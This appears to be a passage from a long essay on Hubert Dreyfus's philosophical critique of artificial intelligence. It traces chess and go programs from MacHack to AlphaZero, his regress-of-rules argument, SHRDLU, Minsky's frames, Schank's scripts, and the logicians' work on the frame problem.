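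Dreyfus was right about the sentence, and some later retellings distort it further. A post on the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study technology, says he believed that a computer could not beat even a child. But he did make other forecasts about chess, and these were wrong. He wrote in the memo that because heuristics discard some winning combinations, "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot", and that activities like chess can be programmed "to only a small extent". In 1972 he wrote that MacHack seemed to have stopped improving, and that the limitations of digital computers gave every reason to expect this.

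### Deep Blue

Dreyfus also cited a difficult tournament position in which MacHack considered 26,000 alternatives in fifteen minutes and found an excellent move. A person would have considered 100 or 200. Dreyfus took the gap as a sign that people do something other than search. That was a reasonable inference about people, but the gap doesn't prevent a fast enough machine from playing well.

IBM's Deep Blue was fast enough to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, thirty years after the date in Simon's forecast. It won the six-game match 3½ to 2½. It examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second, using 480 chips designed for chess. IBM's team, with help from grandmasters, had also programmed it to score thousands of features of a position.

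Deep Blue could choose a move without examining all 30ⁿ sequences of n single moves. Suppose a program has found that one move leads to an even game. If it then finds that the opponent can answer a second move by winning a piece, it can reject that move without checking the other replies, because the first move is better. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, always gives the same choice as a full search to the same depth. At best, it reduces 30ⁿ sequences to about 2 × 30ⁿᐟ². For ten single moves, that means about 50 million sequences instead of 590 trillion, and Deep Blue could examine 50 million in less than a second. Programmers were already using the method in the 1960s, and it weakens Dreyfus's claim that a program must either discard good moves or face too many possibilities to examine.

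The match settled the forecast about machines. It also gave some support to the description of human play. Kasparov could consider at most a few positions a second, so he must have chosen them very well to nearly draw the match.

### Networks that propose moves

Deep Blue's method did not work for go, which Dreyfus had put in the same class as chess. A go player has around 250 legal moves, and counting stones does not show who is ahead. Programs stayed well below the best professionals until March 2016, when AlphaGo, built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo used neural networks to pick the moves worth searching. So Dreyfus had been right that counting out moves would not be enough in some games.

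DeepMind then developed AlphaZero, which learned chess, go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Its network takes in the whole board and gives two outputs: a probability for each legal move, which indicates how promising it is, and an estimate of the final result. A search then tests the suggestions. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

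where Q is the average result the move has had in the search so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried this move there, and c sets how much weight the network's suggestion gets. Promising moves therefore come first. Each trial reduces a move's bonus, so the search goes elsewhere unless the results stay good.

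AlphaZero started with random play and trained for nine hours, over about 44 million games against itself. After each game, training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the game's result. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth of Stockfish's 60 million.

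This is close to the division of labour in the player's transcript. The network responds to the whole position before any counting begins, and no programmer wrote down what makes a move look promising. The network runs on digital computers, so, in chess at least, a digital computer can do the work of zeroing in. AlphaZero still counts far more than a person does, at 60,000 positions a second, or 3.6 million a minute. The network also learned which moves are promising from searching, by learning to predict what the search would find.

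In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind built a network that played chess without search. They used Stockfish, which does search, to grade the legal moves in positions from ten million games, about 15 billion examples in all, and trained the network to predict the grades. During play, the network scored each legal move and chose the best, without examining any replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Because its only input was the current position, it could not tell when a move would repeat an earlier position. It also sometimes failed to win from completely winning positions.

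A network like this may still look ahead internally. Also in 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaZero, without its search. In positions with one clearly best line, they could often tell from the network's internal activity which move it would play on its next turn, after the opponent's reply. This is some evidence that a quick judgment can contain a little hidden counting, which Dreyfus thought there was no reason to suppose. But the evidence comes from a machine, and people may make such judgments differently.

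Dreyfus asked in 1992 whether a network trained on chess would detect features such as unbalanced pawn structure. If the features it detected were the ones masters think about, he wrote, the network would have found the theory of chess that symbolic AI had long looked for. Thomas McGrath and colleagues examined AlphaZero in 2022 and could read many human concepts, including king safety, from its internal activity. This is only part of the theory Dreyfus described, because nobody has turned what AlphaZero learned into written rules that match its play.

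Networks can also miss things that people see at once. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a go program stronger than any human player. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used the same tactic himself and beat a program based on KataGo in 14 games out of 15.

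Ratings from different pools of players are not strictly comparable, but the scale of the change is clear:

| Program | Positions examined per second | Playing strength |
|---|---|---|
| MacHack, 1967 | About 30, in the fifteen-minute example | 1400 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 100–200 million | Beat Kasparov, rated about 2800 |
| AlphaZero, 2018 | 60,000 | About 50 points above Stockfish in their match |
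| DeepMind's network without search, 2024 | None beyond scoring the legal moves | 2895 against people in fast online games |
| Stockfish, 2026 | Tens of millions on a fast desktop computer | Above 3600 on lists for programs |

Stockfish now judges positions with trained networks as well, and its programmers removed the last of its hand-written evaluation in 2024. No one has reached an official rating of 2900. Leading players use such programs to prepare for games against one another.

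All these programs start from a complete description of the board. Dreyfus had already identified this in 1965 as the difference between chess and ordinary life. In chess, a finite set of concepts covers everything that can matter, but a person making an everyday decision has no such set.

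## Rules that need further rules

Dreyfus's main argument of principle is that a program that follows explicit rules needs a complete list of what can matter, and that nobody can write such a list for everyday life. He reached this argument by asking why researchers stayed confident after their programs had stalled. In his 1972 book, he traced their confidence to four assumptions that he thought they took for granted even though each might be false.

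### The four assumptions

- The biological assumption is that at some level, usually that of the nerve cells, the brain works in discrete steps, with something like on/off switches.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works on separate items of information by following formal rules, as a program does.
- The epistemological assumption is about knowledge. It holds that everything people know can be formalized. For any behaviour that is not arbitrary, there are rules that describe it, and a computer can use those rules to reproduce it.
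- The ontological assumption is about what exists. It holds that the world consists of facts that are logically independent of one another, so everything an intelligent being needs to know comes in items that mean the same in every situation.

How much researchers had to assume depended on their aim. Newell and Simon wanted programs that solve problems by the same steps as people, an approach Dreyfus calls cognitive simulation. Minsky and his students wanted machines that behave intelligently by any method that works.

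| Assumption | Needed to copy people's steps? | Needed to get the same results by any method? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | No, though it made the aim look easier | No |
| Psychological | Yes | No |
| Epistemological | Yes | Yes |
| Ontological | Yes | Yes |

Riding a bicycle illustrates the difference between the psychological and epistemological assumptions. A rider who stays upright steers along a series of curves, and the sharpness of each curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. The psychological assumption implies that riders follow this formula, presumably without knowing it. The epistemological assumption requires only that the formula exists and that a machine could use it to ride, so it is the weaker claim and harder to refute.

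Dreyfus treated the biological assumption as a scientific question and thought the evidence was against it. He argued that whether the brain is digital depends on how nerve cells carry information, not just on the fact that each cell either fires or doesn't. The brain would be a digital device if each pulse stood for a symbol, but it works more like an analogue one if the rate of firing carries the information, as the mathematician John von Neumann suspected. Even a digital brain would not have helped Newell and Simon much, because it might be a huge array of randomly connected cells. A program can simulate such an array, but Dreyfus wrote that this program does not work by heuristic rules.

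Dreyfus was harsher about the psychological assumption. Newell and Simon had reported that one of their programs completely explained a person's behaviour on a task, with five exceptions. Dreyfus compared this to Galileo announcing a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. That is a high standard for a young science. His better complaint was that when the program took a step the person had not mentioned, Newell and Simon could suppose the person had taken it unconsciously. They then cited the programs as evidence that people think in such steps.

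Dreyfus took his example of the ontological assumption from John McCarthy, who directed AI research at Stanford. McCarthy wanted to describe situations, such as being at home, in a formal language, and he defined a situation as the complete state of affairs at one instant. Dreyfus replied that a man can be at home while he is out in the backyard, or stand inside a house he owns and not be at home because he hasn't moved his furniture in yet. Dreyfus accepted that any particular situation might be identical with some physical state, but he denied that a kind of situation, such as being at home, matches any kind of physical state.

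### The argument step by step

Dreyfus began with rules of language. "The idea is in the pen" is an odd sentence, but people talking about promising authors would understand it. A program with rules about which objects fit into which pens could only reject the sentence or guess. A programmer might add a rule to allow this exception, but speakers could break that rule too and rely on the context to make themselves understood. Dreyfus admitted that this argument was not conclusive, since people may be wrong to feel that they could always break the next rule and still be understood.

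He thought Wittgenstein's point that every rule needs interpreting was stronger, because it leads to an infinite regress: each rule needs another rule for applying it. Taken alone, though, this cannot be an objection to computers. If a machine needed a rule for applying every rule, it could not add two numbers. Dreyfus accepted that the regress stops in a computer, because the machine responds directly to certain inputs, such as a hole in a punched card or the brightness of one point in a television picture. His objection was that such inputs have no meaning until a program relates them to one another, and that how it should do so depends on the context. The argument then runs as follows:

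1. What a fact means, and whether it matters, depends on the context.
2. A program is not already in a context, as a person is. It has to recognise the context, and it can do so only by applying a rule to certain features.
3. Any scene has an unlimited number of features, and most of them could mean several things. Only a wider context settles which features to use and how to take them.
4. The program therefore has to recognise the wider context, and steps 2 and 3 apply again.
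5. The chain can end only if some features mean the same in every context, or if there is a widest context that needs no recognising.
6. There seem to be no features with such fixed meanings for adult human beings. The widest context is human life as a whole, which people take for granted and cannot write down as a list of facts.
7. A program of explicit rules can therefore get started only where a programmer has used a human sense of the situation to choose the features in advance.

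Step 6 is partly an empirical claim about people. A herring gull chick begs for food when it sees a red spot. If enough objects or words had such a fixed effect on people, a programmer could base a program on them. Dreyfus called his arguments against AI "conditional" because they depend on people having no such triggers.

### Knives and horses

Dreyfus gives the example of a program processing a text that mentions a knife. The program must identify the setting as domestic, medical or a fight before it can determine what the knife is for. Once it has identified a domestic setting, it can usually infer that the people are about to eat, and interpret the other objects and remarks accordingly.

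The program still has to identify the setting as domestic. The programmer could have it look for plates and food, but a hospital canteen has those too, and people sometimes attack each other at dinner. The program then needs wider context, such as what kind of building this is or how these people are getting on, which it has to infer from further features. Dreyfus thought that at each stage the programmer chooses which features to include by drawing on what any person knows about meals and quarrels. In an unusual case, a feature the programmer left out may be the one that matters.

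Betting on a horse race shows the same difficulty. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, its past performance, the jockey and the competition. Dreyfus allowed that a machine restricted to these facts might do better than the average handicapper, a person who forecasts races. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may just have had a fight with the owner. A human handicapper does not know everything either, but can see that such a fact matters when it comes up.

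The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor extended the example, in a passage that Dreyfus quotes, by supposing that the jockey's mother died yesterday. A programmer could store the general fact that people often do less than their best after a death in the family, but would be unlikely to label it as a fact about betting because it bears on countless other things. The machine could instead collect everything it knows about jockeys, men and horses, but that would include facts about centaurs. It could test each fact for its effect on the race, including the election of the jockey's second cousin as dogcatcher in another city, but it would never finish. If it skipped some kinds of fact to save time, it would sometimes do worse than a person with the same information.

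In Dreyfus's view, choosing facts at random would not help, because the program would still need a list of all the kinds of fact to choose from. Chess has such a list, so a player never has to think about the weight of the pieces, although someone manufacturing chess sets might.

According to Taylor, the handicapper does not search. He wants to pick a winner and understands a race as an effort that can go wrong in many ways, so the mother's name stands out when he reads the obituaries. This describes the experience well but does not explain how the name comes to stand out. The comparison is also uneven, because the handicapper has to deal with one fact he happens to read, while the machine has to go through everything it knows. A machine that read the same newspaper would have to judge only whether that death mattered.

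### Where the chain might stop

Step 1 is hard to deny for language. Bar-Hillel had argued that no program could understand "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for his toy box. Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know the relative sizes of boxes and fountain pens. Minsky suggested giving the program some common-sense geometry. Dreyfus replied that if someone whispers the sentence in a James Bond film, the box may well be in the fountain pen. The listener knows the same facts about size in both cases, but what he can infer from them depends on the situation.

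Bar-Hillel had also said that the number of facts people know is in some sense infinite. Dreyfus thought this claimed too much, since a machine could store a limited number of facts and derive others from them. He even allowed that storage methods such as hash coding might one day solve the problem of finding facts quickly. Hash coding calculates an item's place in memory from the item itself, so the machine can go almost straight to it however long the list is. This helps when the program already has a specific item to look up. A program could use it to find the jockey's mother under the jockey's name, but not to work out that her death affects the race.

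Step 3 is the weakest because it requires the program to settle the wider context before it can interpret any clue. Dreyfus noticed that people instead use the words and the situation to interpret each other. He thought a digital computer had to do this in separate operations, starting with the context. But a program can consider several contexts at once and use uncertain clues to choose between them.

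Suppose a program sees a knife and gives the domestic, medical and fight settings starting probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 per cent. It then detects a lamp directly above a table, which it expects in 20 per cent of domestic scenes, 90 per cent of medical ones and 5 per cent of fights. It also detects a face mask, which it expects in 1, 90 and 10 per cent. If the clues are independent of each other within each setting, the program can multiply the figures:

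- Domestic: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0016
- Medical: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081
- Fight: 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005

The medical setting accounts for 0.081 of a total of 0.0831, or about 97 per cent. The program did not have to identify a wider context first, even though neither the lamp nor the mask has a fixed meaning. Individually unreliable clues can be reliable together, so step 5 leaves out a way for the chain to end.

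Dreyfus could still have replied that somebody chose the settings, the clues and the percentages. In discussing how people recognise a social occasion, he points out that they consider what others are wearing and doing, but not how many insects are in the room. The programmer who lists lamps and masks has already made that kind of choice. The calculation removes the endless chain of rules, but it still depends on the programmer unless the machine can learn for itself which clues to use.

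Dreyfus also considered a program that carries its context over from the previous moment, as people do. He argued that this only moves the difficulty back in time, since the program still needs a first context. He had the same doubt about a machine that learns like a baby.

### Turing's reply and Papert's

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the digital computer, had discussed a similar objection in 1950. According to this objection, people cannot be machines because nobody can write a set of rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. Turing agreed that nobody could write such a set of rules, but he rejected the conclusion. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, such as a man squeaking if you pinch him. People can consciously follow rules of conduct, while laws of behaviour describe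 what their bodies will do whether or not anyone knows those laws. People can see that they have no complete set of rules of conduct, but it is much harder to establish that there are no complete laws of behaviour.

As an example, Turing described a small program he had written that returned a sixteen-figure number for any sixteen-figure number it was given. He defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would respond to a new number. The program followed exact laws, but an observer could watch it for a long time without finding them.

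Dreyfus thought this a good answer to Wittgenstein's point about rules, but asked why anyone should presume that the laws exist. He also found "laws of behaviour" ambiguous. The movements of a human body presumably obey the laws of physics, but it does not follow that what people do, described as betting or carving meat, obeys laws that a programmer could state in those terms. This distinction is fair. Turing had shown only that failing to find rules does not prove there are none, but his reply still weakens step 2, because a machine might behave correctly according to laws that mention neither meals nor bets.

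Papert's 1968 memo, which predates the book and answers Dreyfus's earlier papers, bears on the same step. Papert argued that Dreyfus had far too simple an idea of what programs can do. The letter x is a definite symbol even when it leaves open which number it stands for. Similarly, a program can store the word "knife" as a definite string of bits without having settled whether the knife is a weapon. Papert also wrote that computers don't have to conform to crude models of behaviour, so Merleau-Ponty's criticisms of those models don't count against robots.

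Papert also accused Dreyfus of rejecting a whole class of programs whenever he could not see how one procedure would work. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if the only way to find an item in a long list were to check every entry. Papert also warned against relying on introspection, since he could not tell from the experience of looking at a clear blue sky that his retina was a mosaic of separate cells.

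Dreyfus quotes Minsky's related point that a computer is both an assembly of switches and a network of processes that set goals and evaluate ways of reaching them. Dreyfus answered that the level of description makes no difference, because the data still have to enter the machine as separate, definite elements.

This answer depends on treating two kinds of element as if they were the same. The brightness of one point in a picture is definite and has nothing to do with human life, whereas "This is a carving knife" is a fact about human life, and its importance depends on the situation. A digital computer must receive its data in definite units, but those units can be brightness readings rather than facts about knives. In his concluding chapter, Dreyfus accepted that AI researchers have no trouble identifying such units, and that a machine can recognise them without further rules. But he denied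 that anyone had shown that rules could combine them into objects and situations. His doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that no calculation could do it.

### The exchange with Bernard Williams

Williams discussed the regress in his November 1973 review for The New York Review of Books. He asked what sort of facts about how people live these were, if justifications end in them. They might hold for the whole species or vary between societies, but in either case he saw no reason to think them inexplicable. He thought that unless Dreyfus could show that they had to remain so, it was unclear why a programmer could not give a machine knowledge of them, or of some "weak but adequate version" of them.

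He also questioned the idea that a machine must have all of human life to have any intelligence. Animals behave intelligently without human culture, and researchers could study simpler organisms and partial abilities. He found it absurd to require that a machine always be at least as intelligent as people sometimes are. This objection applies to the horse race example, where Dreyfus faulted the machine because it would *sometimes* miss a fact that a person might notice.

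Dreyfus replied in The New York Review of Books in June 1974. He complained that Williams had looked for a proof of impossibility, although Dreyfus had explicitly said in the book that he was not offering one. He had aimed to explain why programs succeeded when only a few clearly specified kinds of data could matter, as in checkers, and failed when no such restriction was possible, as in translation.

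Dreyfus contrasted this with a survey of AI by the British mathematician James Lighthill, who had found the results of general-purpose programs wholly discouraging. Lighthill blamed many of the failures on how possibilities multiply when a problem has many variables. Dreyfus thought this explanation left researchers free to hope for better heuristics, while his own explained why programs failed where they did.

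Dreyfus did not give way on partial abilities, writing that "intelligence is not a piecemeal affair". He argued that a program that could talk about toy blocks but had no idea of giving, needing or wanting would be less intelligent than a person who can do nothing but calculate. He challenged optimists to show how a program could either ignore the human context or include it.

Williams apologised for not having mentioned that Dreyfus denied offering a proof, but he doubted that Dreyfus had kept to the denial, since at one point the book treats the view that facts are a product of the situation as the "only alternative". He also noted that Dreyfus had again said nothing about animals. Dreyfus's challenge was fair in 1974, when nobody had a program that could meet it. But the book moves between that challenge and an argument of principle, and a challenge that researchers have not yet met is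 weaker than an argument of principle.

### Explicit rules and computation as such

Dreyfus conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate any exactly described process, including the brain's, but he tried to limit this concession. His example was a device that works by letting charged particles in a liquid settle into balance. A digital computer could predict the result by solving the equations for the liquid, but in Dreyfus's view it would be processing only information about the liquid, not the same information as the device. He also thought Minsky and Turing meant something else when they compared people to computers, since planes and boats obey equations too and are not called computers.

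The distinction matters much less to an engineer than to a psychologist studying how people think, because a machine that correctly calculated the brain's responses would still give the right answer about the knife. Williams said he could not understand how this argument was meant to get around the concession. If people learned enough to construct an artificial organism, he reasoned, they would understand how its structure produced its behaviour. He saw no reason in principle why a digital machine could not then model that structure.

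John Haugeland, a philosopher at Berkeley, defended Dreyfus in the same issue of The New York Review of Books. He objected that Williams assumed a brain is a system of parts, each with its own job. Haugeland suggested that the brain's parts and processes might blend together so thoroughly that no digital machine could simulate it, even in principle. Williams agreed that nobody could rule this out in advance. But Haugeland offered it only as a possibility, and Dreyfus's concession would not apply to such a brain anyway, since it covers only processes that someone can describe exactly.

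Dreyfus argued that simulating the brain would take too long, and cited the mathematician Hans Bremermann, who had calculated that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. Dreyfus suggested that the laws of physics might therefore make such a simulation impossible. The figures don't support this, because the limit applies to brains too. A brain of 1,400 grams could process at most about 3 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second, while Bremermann's imaginary computer with the mass of the earth could process about 10⁷⁵. Bremermann's limit alone therefore does not rule out a simulation, although the comparison does not show that one is feasible, since a simulation may need far more steps than the process it copies.

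The book mostly considers two ways to produce intelligent behaviour with a digital computer. A programmer can write rules about facts that people would recognise, such as what knives are for, or can solve the equations of the brain's physics and chemistry. The regress of rules is an objection to the first method, and the length of the calculation is an objection to the second. But a program can also calculate with quantities that represent neither familiar facts nor the brain's chemistry. Dreyfus himself mentioned such a program when he wrote that a computer could simulate a randomly connected network without using heuristic rules. Every step of that program follows an exact rule for adding or multiplying numbers, and none of these rules refers to a context.

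The regress does not rule out digital computation. Dreyfus went too far when he wrote that it was "impossible in principle to use discrete techniques to reproduce directly adult behavior", unless "directly" restricts the claim to rules about explicit facts. The argument is much stronger against those rules, because the programmer has to decide in advance what can matter, and everyday life keeps producing cases nobody thought of. But it still does not show that a program must fail at any particular task. Programmers can make failures rarer by adding rules for each new kind of case, and the argument gives no way to work out how rare they could become.

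## Common sense and the frame problem

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers tested how much they could achieve by giving machines more knowledge. They began with programs for tiny artificial settings, moved on to stored descriptions of everyday scenes, and ended with a collection of facts meant to cover what every adult takes for granted.

### SHRDLU and the micro-worlds

When *What Computers Can't Do* came out in 1972, AI researchers who reviewed it complained that it left out the best recent work. They most often cited SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd had written at MIT. Users could type to it in English and get replies about a simulated robot arm and a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box.

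In his 1979 introduction, Dreyfus reprints part of a conversation with the program. When the user asked for a big red block, the program first moved a green block out of the way. When told to grasp "the pyramid", it replied that it did not know which of the three pyramids the user meant. Later, after mentioning a blue pyramid in the box, it interpreted "the pyramid" as that one. It could also work out what "it" and "one" referred to in a long command, and determine that tables cannot pick up blocks.

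SHRDLU could do this because Winograd had tied each word to a procedure. "Pick up" called a routine that moved the arm, while "big" and "red" called tests on the stored description of each object. The program had a complete list of what was on the table, so these tests always had an answer.

Minsky and Papert called such a setting a micro-world. In a 1970 memo they admitted that it was a "fairyland", where almost every statement would be false if made about the real world. They still hoped to build a collection of micro-worlds and work from it towards everyday understanding. In one of their examples, a girl called Janet tells another child that his ball isn't very good and offers him her lollipop for it. To follow this, a program needs some knowledge of owning, bargaining, persuading, pretending, and how children compare food with toys. They wrote that the list of such concepts seems endless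 at first but is only large, and that new ones become harder to find after a while.

In 1973 Minsky and Papert reported that several people had tried to add to SHRDLU without much success, because its workings were so complicated. A 1975 MIT proposal acknowledged that extending it to larger worlds had "not proved straightforward".

Dreyfus thought the problem was the idea of a micro-world. In the published conversation, the user says that the blue pyramid is his, and SHRDLU then answers a question about what he owns. Simon, usually Dreyfus's opponent, pointed out that the program only checked whether an object had the tag "owned". A program that understood owning could look for a receipt, or respond differently when someone asked it to move another person's box. Understanding receipts requires knowing about buying and selling, which requires knowing about money and law. Dreyfus concluded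 that programmers can't finish a small, separate topic of owning a block and then connect it to others, because owning makes sense only to someone who already knows the rest.

SHRDLU's history fits Dreyfus's explanation, but also the more ordinary one that the program was too tangled to modify. The next programs were a better test because their designers set out to represent everyday situations.

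### Frames and scripts

Minsky proposed in the mid-1970s that people understand a scene by calling up a stored outline of its type, which he called a frame. A frame for a child's birthday party has slots for details such as the guests, presents and food. Each slot has a default, a value that a program assumes until it learns otherwise. If a story mentions a party but not a cake, the program can assume there was one. Dreyfus called this a step forward, because he had complained in 1972 that no program used expectations.

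Roger Schank's group at Yale developed a version for sequences of events, which Schank called scripts. His restaurant script has four roles (customer, waitress, chef and cashier) and four scenes:

1. The customer enters, finds a table and sits down.
2. The customer reads the menu, decides and tells the waitress.
3. The food arrives and the customer eats it.
4. The customer asks for the bill, tips the waitress, pays the cashier and leaves.

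Schank wrote each step of the script in terms of eleven basic acts, such as moving an object or transferring possession of it. Given a story in which a man orders a hamburger and later leaves, a program with the script can answer that he ate it and paid, although neither detail is in the story.

Dreyfus replied with questions the script could not answer. When the waitress came to the table, was she wearing clothes? Did she walk forwards or backwards? Did the customer put the food in his mouth or in his ear? He argued that if a program replies "I don't know", it has understood nothing about restaurants, and its correct answers were tricks or lucky guesses.

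Dreyfus's conclusion is too strong, because a program that can infer who paid has got something right about restaurants. A programmer would also need only a minute to add the fact that waitresses wear clothes. But nobody had thought to add it, or the countless other facts that stories leave out because every reader knows them.

Dreyfus also asked how the program would choose a script. People go into restaurants to use the telephone, ask for change, look for work, repair the dishwasher or hide from the police. Schank suggested marking the restaurant script as not applying during a delivery, but he would have needed a similar exception for every other errand. A program could start the restaurant script at the door and drop it when no menu came, but Dreyfus thought readers don't do this, because they usually know from the start that a man who has come to fix the dishwasher isn't there to eat.

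Dreyfus's most general objection was that any rule about what is normal leads to an endless series of qualifications. His example came from a program that Eugene Charniak, a student of Minsky's, was writing to understand children's stories. In one story, Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday, but Penny tells her that Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. To see that "it" means the new kite, a reader has to know that people who have one of something don't normally want a second. Dreyfus pointed out that this isn't true of marbles or cookies. Someone could list these as exceptions, but the exceptions would need qualifications too. One cookie is plenty if it is three feet across, and a thousand marbles are too many for most children, though perhaps not for a marble fanatic.

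### What the frame problem is

McCarthy and the British computer scientist Patrick Hayes had encountered a related difficulty in 1969, which they called the frame problem (the name is unrelated to Minsky's frames). They wanted a program to choose its actions by proving, in formal logic, what each action would lead to. In their example, a person looks up a telephone number and then dials it. They could not complete the proof until they added a statement that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Formal logic has no built-in rule that things stay as they are, so a programmer has to state what each action leaves unchanged. They noted that with *n* actions and *m* changeable facts, this might take *mn* statements.

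Suppose a robot shares a room with a box, a lamp and a door. Five facts can change, and the robot has five actions:

| Action | Robot's place | Box's place | Box's colour | Lamp on or off | Door open or shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | changes | same | same | same | same |
| Push the box | changes | changes | same | same | same |
| Paint the box | same | same | changes | same | same |
| Press the lamp switch | same | same | same | changes | same |
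| Move the door | same | same | same | same | changes |

Of the 25 entries, 6 are changes and 19 are not. Each of the 19 needs its own statement, called a "frame axiom". For example, one frame axiom is that if the box is red and the robot presses the lamp switch, the box is still red. Without that statement, the program cannot rule out that pressing the switch turned the box blue. With 100 actions, 1,000 facts and three changes per action, the programmer has to describe 300 changes and 99,700 cases in which an action leaves a fact unchanged.

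Many programs avoided the frame problem by not proving anything about what stays the same. STRIPS, the planning program that the Stanford Research Institute wrote for its robot Shakey around 1970, had a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete for each action, and left everything else in memory unchanged. This works well if the lists are complete. The frame problem remained for researchers who wanted the same result from logic, so they could show that the program's conclusions followed from the facts it was given.

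Philosophers soon used the term "frame problem" more broadly, for the problem of telling which consequences of an action are relevant. In 1984 Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a story about a robot that must rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still working through irrelevant ones, having just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, is still listing the thousands it should ignore when its time runs out.

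Dreyfus, too, came to use "frame problem" for the question of how a program can determine which of its stored facts a change affects. Hayes objected that this was a different problem, and the kite story shows why. The narrow problem is to conclude that Jack's old kite is still red after Janet has been to the shop. The wider one, the relevance problem, is to pick out the old kite, from all the program's stored facts about Jack, kites, shops and birthdays, as a reason not to buy a new one. A program could solve the narrow problem perfectly and still have no way of solving the relevance problem.

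### The logicians' reply

In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but in everyday reasoning it can. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird assumes that Tweety can fly, then changes their mind on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. In 1980 McCarthy, Raymond Reiter, and Drew McDermott with Jon Doyle each published a formal system for this kind of reasoning, which is called non-monotonic. McCarthy's version assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. All the frame axioms can then be replaced by a single general rule that facts stay as they are unless something abnormal happens to them.

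This is also a reply to Dreyfus's argument about marbles and cookies. A program can conclude that Jack does not want a second kite without first ruling out every exception, and withdraw the conclusion if one turns up. So rules about what is normal don't force a program into an endless series of checks. But the programmer still has to supply the exceptions, and a program without one for marbles will wrongly conclude that Jack doesn't want more of them if he already has some.

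In 1986 Steve Hanks and McDermott, both then at Yale, described a problem with the general rule. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man called Fred. The gun should stay loaded during the wait, and Fred should die. That story contains one abnormal event, Fred's death. In another story, the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. This story also contains one abnormal event, the unloading, so the rule cannot choose between them.

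Logicians found several ways round this. Reiter's solution of 1991 uses one statement for each fact, covering every action at once. For the robot's room, one statement would be:

*The box is red after an action if and only if the action was painting it red, or it was red before and the action was not painting it another colour.*

Pressing the switch isn't painting, so the box stays red. Five such statements cover all 25 entries in the table. In the larger example, 1,000 statements replace the 99,700 frame axioms and also cover the 300 changes. In 1997 Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist in London, published a book called *Solving the Frame Problem*, and most logicians now regard the narrow problem as largely solved.

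The solution assumes that the programmer has listed everything that can change each fact. Indirect effects make this harder, since pushing the box also moves a book lying on it. Unexpected obstacles do too, as in McCarthy's example of a car that will not start because someone has put a potato in the exhaust pipe. Logicians have methods for both, but someone must first write down the laws about books and potatoes. The methods let a program work out what follows from its knowledge, but they don't supply that knowledge or identify which part of a large store to consult when Penny mentions a kite.

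### Winograd, McDermott and McCarthy

After SHRDLU, the program that had made him famous, Winograd gave up on its approach and worked with Daniel Bobrow of Xerox on KRL, a language for describing things by their resemblance to typical examples. He used the word "bachelor" to show why strict definitions fail. The word seems to mean an unmarried man, but it sounds odd when applied to a bishop, or to a man who has lived with his partner and their daughter for years. At a party, it might well apply to a man who married a friend only to avoid the draft and who dates other women. Dreyfus admired this work but asked how the program would determine which resemblances mattered at the moment. Winograd admitted that the problem of choosing which frames to try was still open.

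By the mid-1980s Winograd had lost faith in symbolic AI and was teaching Heidegger to computer science students at Stanford. *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language* (Dreyfus, 1998) quotes his 1984 verdict that it was impossible "at present – and conceivably forever" to write programs that came close to fully imitating human understanding of language, because nobody could formalize the context that gives words their meaning. This opinion carries more weight from Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, than it would from a philosopher. It is still a judgment about the methods he knew, and "conceivably" leaves room for doubt. McDermott, who had helped invent non-monotonic logic, also changed his mind. In 1987 he published a paper arguing that the attempt to base common sense on logic was not working.

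McCarthy (1986), in a note headed *Reply to Dreyfus's*, accepted the brothers' history of the field as approximately correct, but he continued his work. He had proposed giving programs common sense as early as 1958 and had always thought it would be difficult, so slow progress did not surprise him. He also knew that programs badly needed common sense. McCarthy (1996) gave the example of MYCIN, a program that recommended treatment for infections. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN prescribed two weeks of an antibiotic. This would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of diarrhoea long before the treatment ended.

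In 1996 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed five reviews of *What Computers Still Can't Do*, including one by McCarthy. He defended only the part of symbolic AI that uses logic. Dreyfus had called symbolic AI a degenerating research programme, one that has stopped producing new results, and McCarthy doubted that Dreyfus had read enough recent work to know. McCarthy's main evidence of progress was non-monotonic reasoning. Another reviewer, the sociologist Harry Collins, was friendlier. In *Embedded or embodied* (1996), he granted that Dreyfus's predictions had been good but criticised how Dreyfus divided formal from informal knowledge.

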